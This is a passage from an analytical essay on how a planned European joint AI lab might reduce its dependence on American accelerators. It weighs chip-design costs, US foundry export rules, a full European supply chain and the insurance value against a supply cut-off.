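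Those sums come to €280 million, although only part of the initiative's money went to Rhea. Nvidia's research and development budget for the 2025 fiscal year works out to about the same amount every nine days. Rhea is also a general-purpose processor, so JUPITER would still have needed Nvidia's accelerators even if Rhea had arrived on time.

Nobody has announced a data-centre accelerator for EFAI. Chip plans were announced in Paris on 2 December 2026, and according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML have promised large design centres for "high-performance semiconductors". But these chips are for AI in cars, aircraft and robots, which has to run trained models on little power. The centres could still train designers whom a joint lab might later hire.

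Public money for chip design is spread thinly. The European Commission's *€525 million investment set to drive new generation* describes a platform launched in November to support new design companies. These companies can apply for grants of up to €16 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €525m plan to tackle Europe's chip design crisis* (2026). The largest grant would cover about 3% of the cost of designing one chip for a 3-nanometre process, which the consultancy International Business Strategies has put at about $590 million.

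Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab spends €1 billion on a chip and its software. Each chip costs €10,000 to make and does half the work of an Nvidia chip priced at €32,500, the estimate by Juijn and colleagues. Two of the lab's chips then replace one of Nvidia's and save €12,500. For a pool equal to 11,400 Nvidia chips, the net extra cost is

€1 billion − (11,400 × €12,500) ≈ €860 million.

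The lab would break even on designing its own chip if it replaced 80,000 Nvidia chips, seven times that pool. Google and Amazon use enough chips to afford their own accelerators. A joint lab probably can't afford one unless it shares the chip with national computing centres and European companies.

The chip also has to be good enough for researchers to switch to it. Graphcore, a British company, raised about $700 million and designed an AI accelerator that TSMC manufactured, but it sold few. Researchers already had working code for Nvidia's chips and would not rewrite it unless a new chip was much better or much cheaper. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024 for a reported $600 million or so.

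### The foundry rule

The American foreign direct product rule applies wherever a chip's designer is based, so the limits on serving Chinese partners would still apply if the lab used a European-designed accelerator made by TSMC, just as they do with one from AMD.

The November 2026 rule added conditions on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Under the rule, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), a foundry or packaging company "must presume" that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below is a controlled data-centre chip if it meets certain transistor counts. An "approved" designer can attest that the chip is less powerful. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule removes other ways to rebut the presumption for designers in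 China and a number of other countries.

A joint lab's accelerator really would be a data-centre chip, so rebutting the presumption wouldn't help. If the designer of such a chip is neither "approved" nor "authorized", the rule requires the foundry to get a licence to ship it to any destination. TSMC would need one even to ship the lab's chips to Finland.

Approval depends on an American committee. Applicants must disclose their ownership, describe their products and agree to on-site reviews by BIS, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The committee considers an applicant's ability to prevent misuse of computing resources and its relationships with American and foreign companies, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini. A lab with a Chinese research partner might have to defend that partnership before it could manufacture its own chip.

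"Authorized" status is easier to get but may not last. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out the original conditions. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a close US ally. It may not be located in a restricted country such as China, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in one.

| Designer's home | Can it be "authorized"? |
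|---|---|
| EFAI's seven members | Yes, unless its ultimate parent is in a restricted country |
| Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India | Yes, on the same condition |
| Israel, Singapore, Brazil | No, so it needs "approved" status or a licence for each foundry's shipments |
| China | No |

*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in April, requires designers to apply for approval by 31 December 2026, after which BIS may treat applicants as authorized for 180 days. EFAI's laboratory won't exist by then, so unless BIS moves the date again, the lab would probably need full approval or a partner that has it. The first list of approved designers, from January 2025, named 33 companies. Most were American, but the list included Nokia, Infineon and NXP, which come from three of EFAI's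 member states.

The rule may already be slowing ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back several shipments, including some for designers outside China, while it checked them. TSMC hasn't confirmed this. Moving production to South Korea wouldn't avoid the rule, which covers factories there too. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will be harmed.

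BIS wrote these conditions mainly to stop Chinese designers from using foreign foundries, and they treat EFAI's members favourably. But the United States could withdraw that treatment from a country or a company. It has also used its control over chip design software, which comes mostly from two American companies and a German-owned one based in the United States. In May 2025 it made these companies stop selling the software to China, then lifted the ban about five weeks later as part of a trade deal.

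### A full chain on members' soil

Making the chips at home would mean that Taiwan and South Korea could no longer refuse to supply them. Japan is attempting this through Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with heavy state support. Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027 and expects to need about ¥5 trillion (roughly €28 billion). Even TSMC, which has far more experience, took about four and a half years from announcing its first advanced Arizona factory to volume production.

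An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which no European company makes. SK Hynix budgeted 20 trillion won (about €12 billion) for one new memory factory, and an advanced packaging plant planned for northern Italy was to cost €3.2 billion. Adding these and €1 billion for the chip's design brings the total to about €44 billion. This is a minimum because it assumes that established companies agree to share what they know.

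One lab would use very little of such a factory's capacity. If the factory processed 20,000 silicon wafers a month and got 25 working accelerators from each, it could make the 11,400 the lab needs in about 16 hours. The members would need other customers to keep it running for the rest of the year, and those customers can already buy from TSMC.

Europe's recent record on leading-edge production is poor. The first EU Chips Act, in force since 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion and raise the EU's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. The Commission claims to have mobilised more than €52 billion, but the share is still under 10%, according to APA-OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). In 2025 the EU's auditors cited a Commission forecast that the share would reach only 11.7% by 2030.

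Part of the explanation is that other regions were investing more. In January 2026, TSMC alone planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, nearly as much as the whole Act had mobilised. Europe also lost its largest leading-edge project in July 2025, when Intel cancelled a €30 billion site in Magdeburg even though Germany had offered about €10 billion in subsidies. TSMC's factory in Dresden is going ahead, but its most advanced process will be in the 16/12-nanometre class, far too old for a competitive accelerator. Intel already makes more advanced chips in Ireland, but it is an American company.

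The Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. It is meant to increase demand for European chips and give earlier warning of shortages, as well as support research and factories. IO+'s *AlixLabs wins €2.5 million EIC grant for chipmaking innovation* (2026) lists faster permits and public purchasing among the proposal's measures. From 2028 the money would come from a general competitiveness fund that also pays for defence research. The Committee of the Regions, which advises the EU's lawmakers, wants a separate chip budget within that fund but hasn't named a sum. It also doesn't want Europe to focus only on chips below 5 nanometres, because it thinks established strengths do more to protect key industries. Building on those strengths is reasonable for carmakers, but it won't give a joint lab a frontier accelerator.

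Even a complete European factory would depend on American law, because it would need etching, coating and measuring machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Replacing those machines would take a second industrial programme, and nobody has estimated what that would cost.

### Price, delay and the governments that could refuse

The table uses a pool equivalent to 11,400 advanced accelerators. The costs are the rough estimates above, and the times are based on the members starting in 2027.

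| | Extra cost | Years to useful volume | Performance gap | Who could still say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accelerators | About €34 million a year, before any American penalties | 1–2 | The Ascend 950 has half the 8-bit speed of a 2022 H100 | China; the United States could punish the lab or its contractors |
| Own design, made in Taiwan or South Korea | About €860 million for one generation | 4–8 | Half the speed if all goes well | The United States, and Taiwan or South Korea |
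| Full chain in Europe | €44 billion or more | 8–15 | Probably a generation or more at first | The United States, through tools and design software; Japan, through chemicals |

The lab could keep buying American chips during those years, so its work wouldn't have to stop. But the longer its own chip was delayed, the further it would fall behind the best accelerators. If those double in speed every two years, a chip that would have been half as fast as the leader would be only an eighth as fast after a four-year delay. The lab would then need eight of its €10,000 chips, or €80,000 worth, to match one €32,500 chip. It would lose money on every chip it made, even if somebody else had paid the €1 billion for the design.

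The cost of competing also rises during the wait. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that the cost of leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Even the lower rate would mean a 32-fold increase over five years. Growth probably can't continue at that rate for so long, but a lab with a budget fixed in 2027 would be much less able to compete by 2032.

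### Insurance against a cut-off

People who would pay for an alternative to American technology see it as insurance. A lab with its own chip might keep working through an American embargo, and that might make the United States less inclined to impose one. Europe's enrichment plants seem to have strengthened Euratom's position in this way. Getting better terms from AMD or Nvidia is a weaker reason to pay for an alternative, because a second American vendor can help with that for far less money.

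The following example, again invented, shows what the insurance is worth. A lab pays €1 billion for its own chip. During a cut-off it can still use the machines it has, so it loses 10% of the value of its research in the first year, 30% in the second and 60% in each later year. A three-year cut-off therefore costs one full year's research, and a five-year cut-off costs 2.2 years' worth. Having its own chip would halve the loss. The required chance of a cut-off is

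€1 billion ÷ (half × years' worth lost × value of a year's research).

| Value of a year's research | One-year cut-off | Three-year cut-off | Five-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | Never pays | Never pays | 91% |
| €5 billion | Never pays | 40% | 18% |
| €10 billion | Never pays | 20% | 9% |

EFAI will spend about €0.2 billion a year, so the middle row would require its research to be worth 25 times its cost. That is a lot to assume of a new institution, though supporters could argue that it is possible for a lab that keeps a whole continent competitive in AI.

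How soon the chip is ready matters almost as much. If it were ready at once and served for ten years, an 18% chance over that period would mean a risk of about 2% a year. If it took six years to develop and covered only the last four, the same 18% chance would require a risk of about 5% a year.

Whether leaving is worth the cost depends most on how long a cutoff would last. The disputes with American allies and companies described earlier were mostly short. Anthropic's models were unavailable to ordinary customers for 18 days, and Euratom's fuel licences stopped for about three months. Spare parts and early orders would keep a lab running through an interruption of either length. Chinese buyers, however, have faced limits on the best American chips since 2022, with little sign of an end. An expensive alternative therefore makes sense only for members who fear a lasting break with the United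 States.

But a chip from TSMC might not survive that kind of break. Washington could use the foundry rule to stop it at the same time as it stopped AMD's. If there were only one chance in four that TSMC kept delivering, the 18% in the table would rise to 73%. A European factory would be safer. Suppose it prevented 80% of the loss. Even if a five-year cut-off were certain, the €44 billion would be worth paying only if the lab's research was worth

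€44 billion ÷ (80% × 2.2) = €25 billion a year.

No planned joint lab comes close to that. Governments might still build the factory for their car, telecoms and defence industries. The lab would then be a minor customer and shouldn't have to pay for the factory.

€1 billion is about all the funding for EFAI's first phase, so a lab of that size would have to choose between developing a chip and doing its research. A new European chip would also have to compete with Nvidia's for the scarce factory time that ICLE describes. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control how they run and govern AI systems, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend negotiated access, pooled regional capacity and continued investment in talent.

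Chinese accelerators are the cheapest fallback, and the lab could wait to buy them until after a cut-off. It would then have no American deliveries left to lose, although its contractors might still fear sanctions and Huawei could charge a desperate customer a high price. Keeping the lab's code portable would speed up the switch and cost far less than developing a new chip. But the members would have to accept Huawei hardware in the lab, which several of them have spent years removing from their phone networks.
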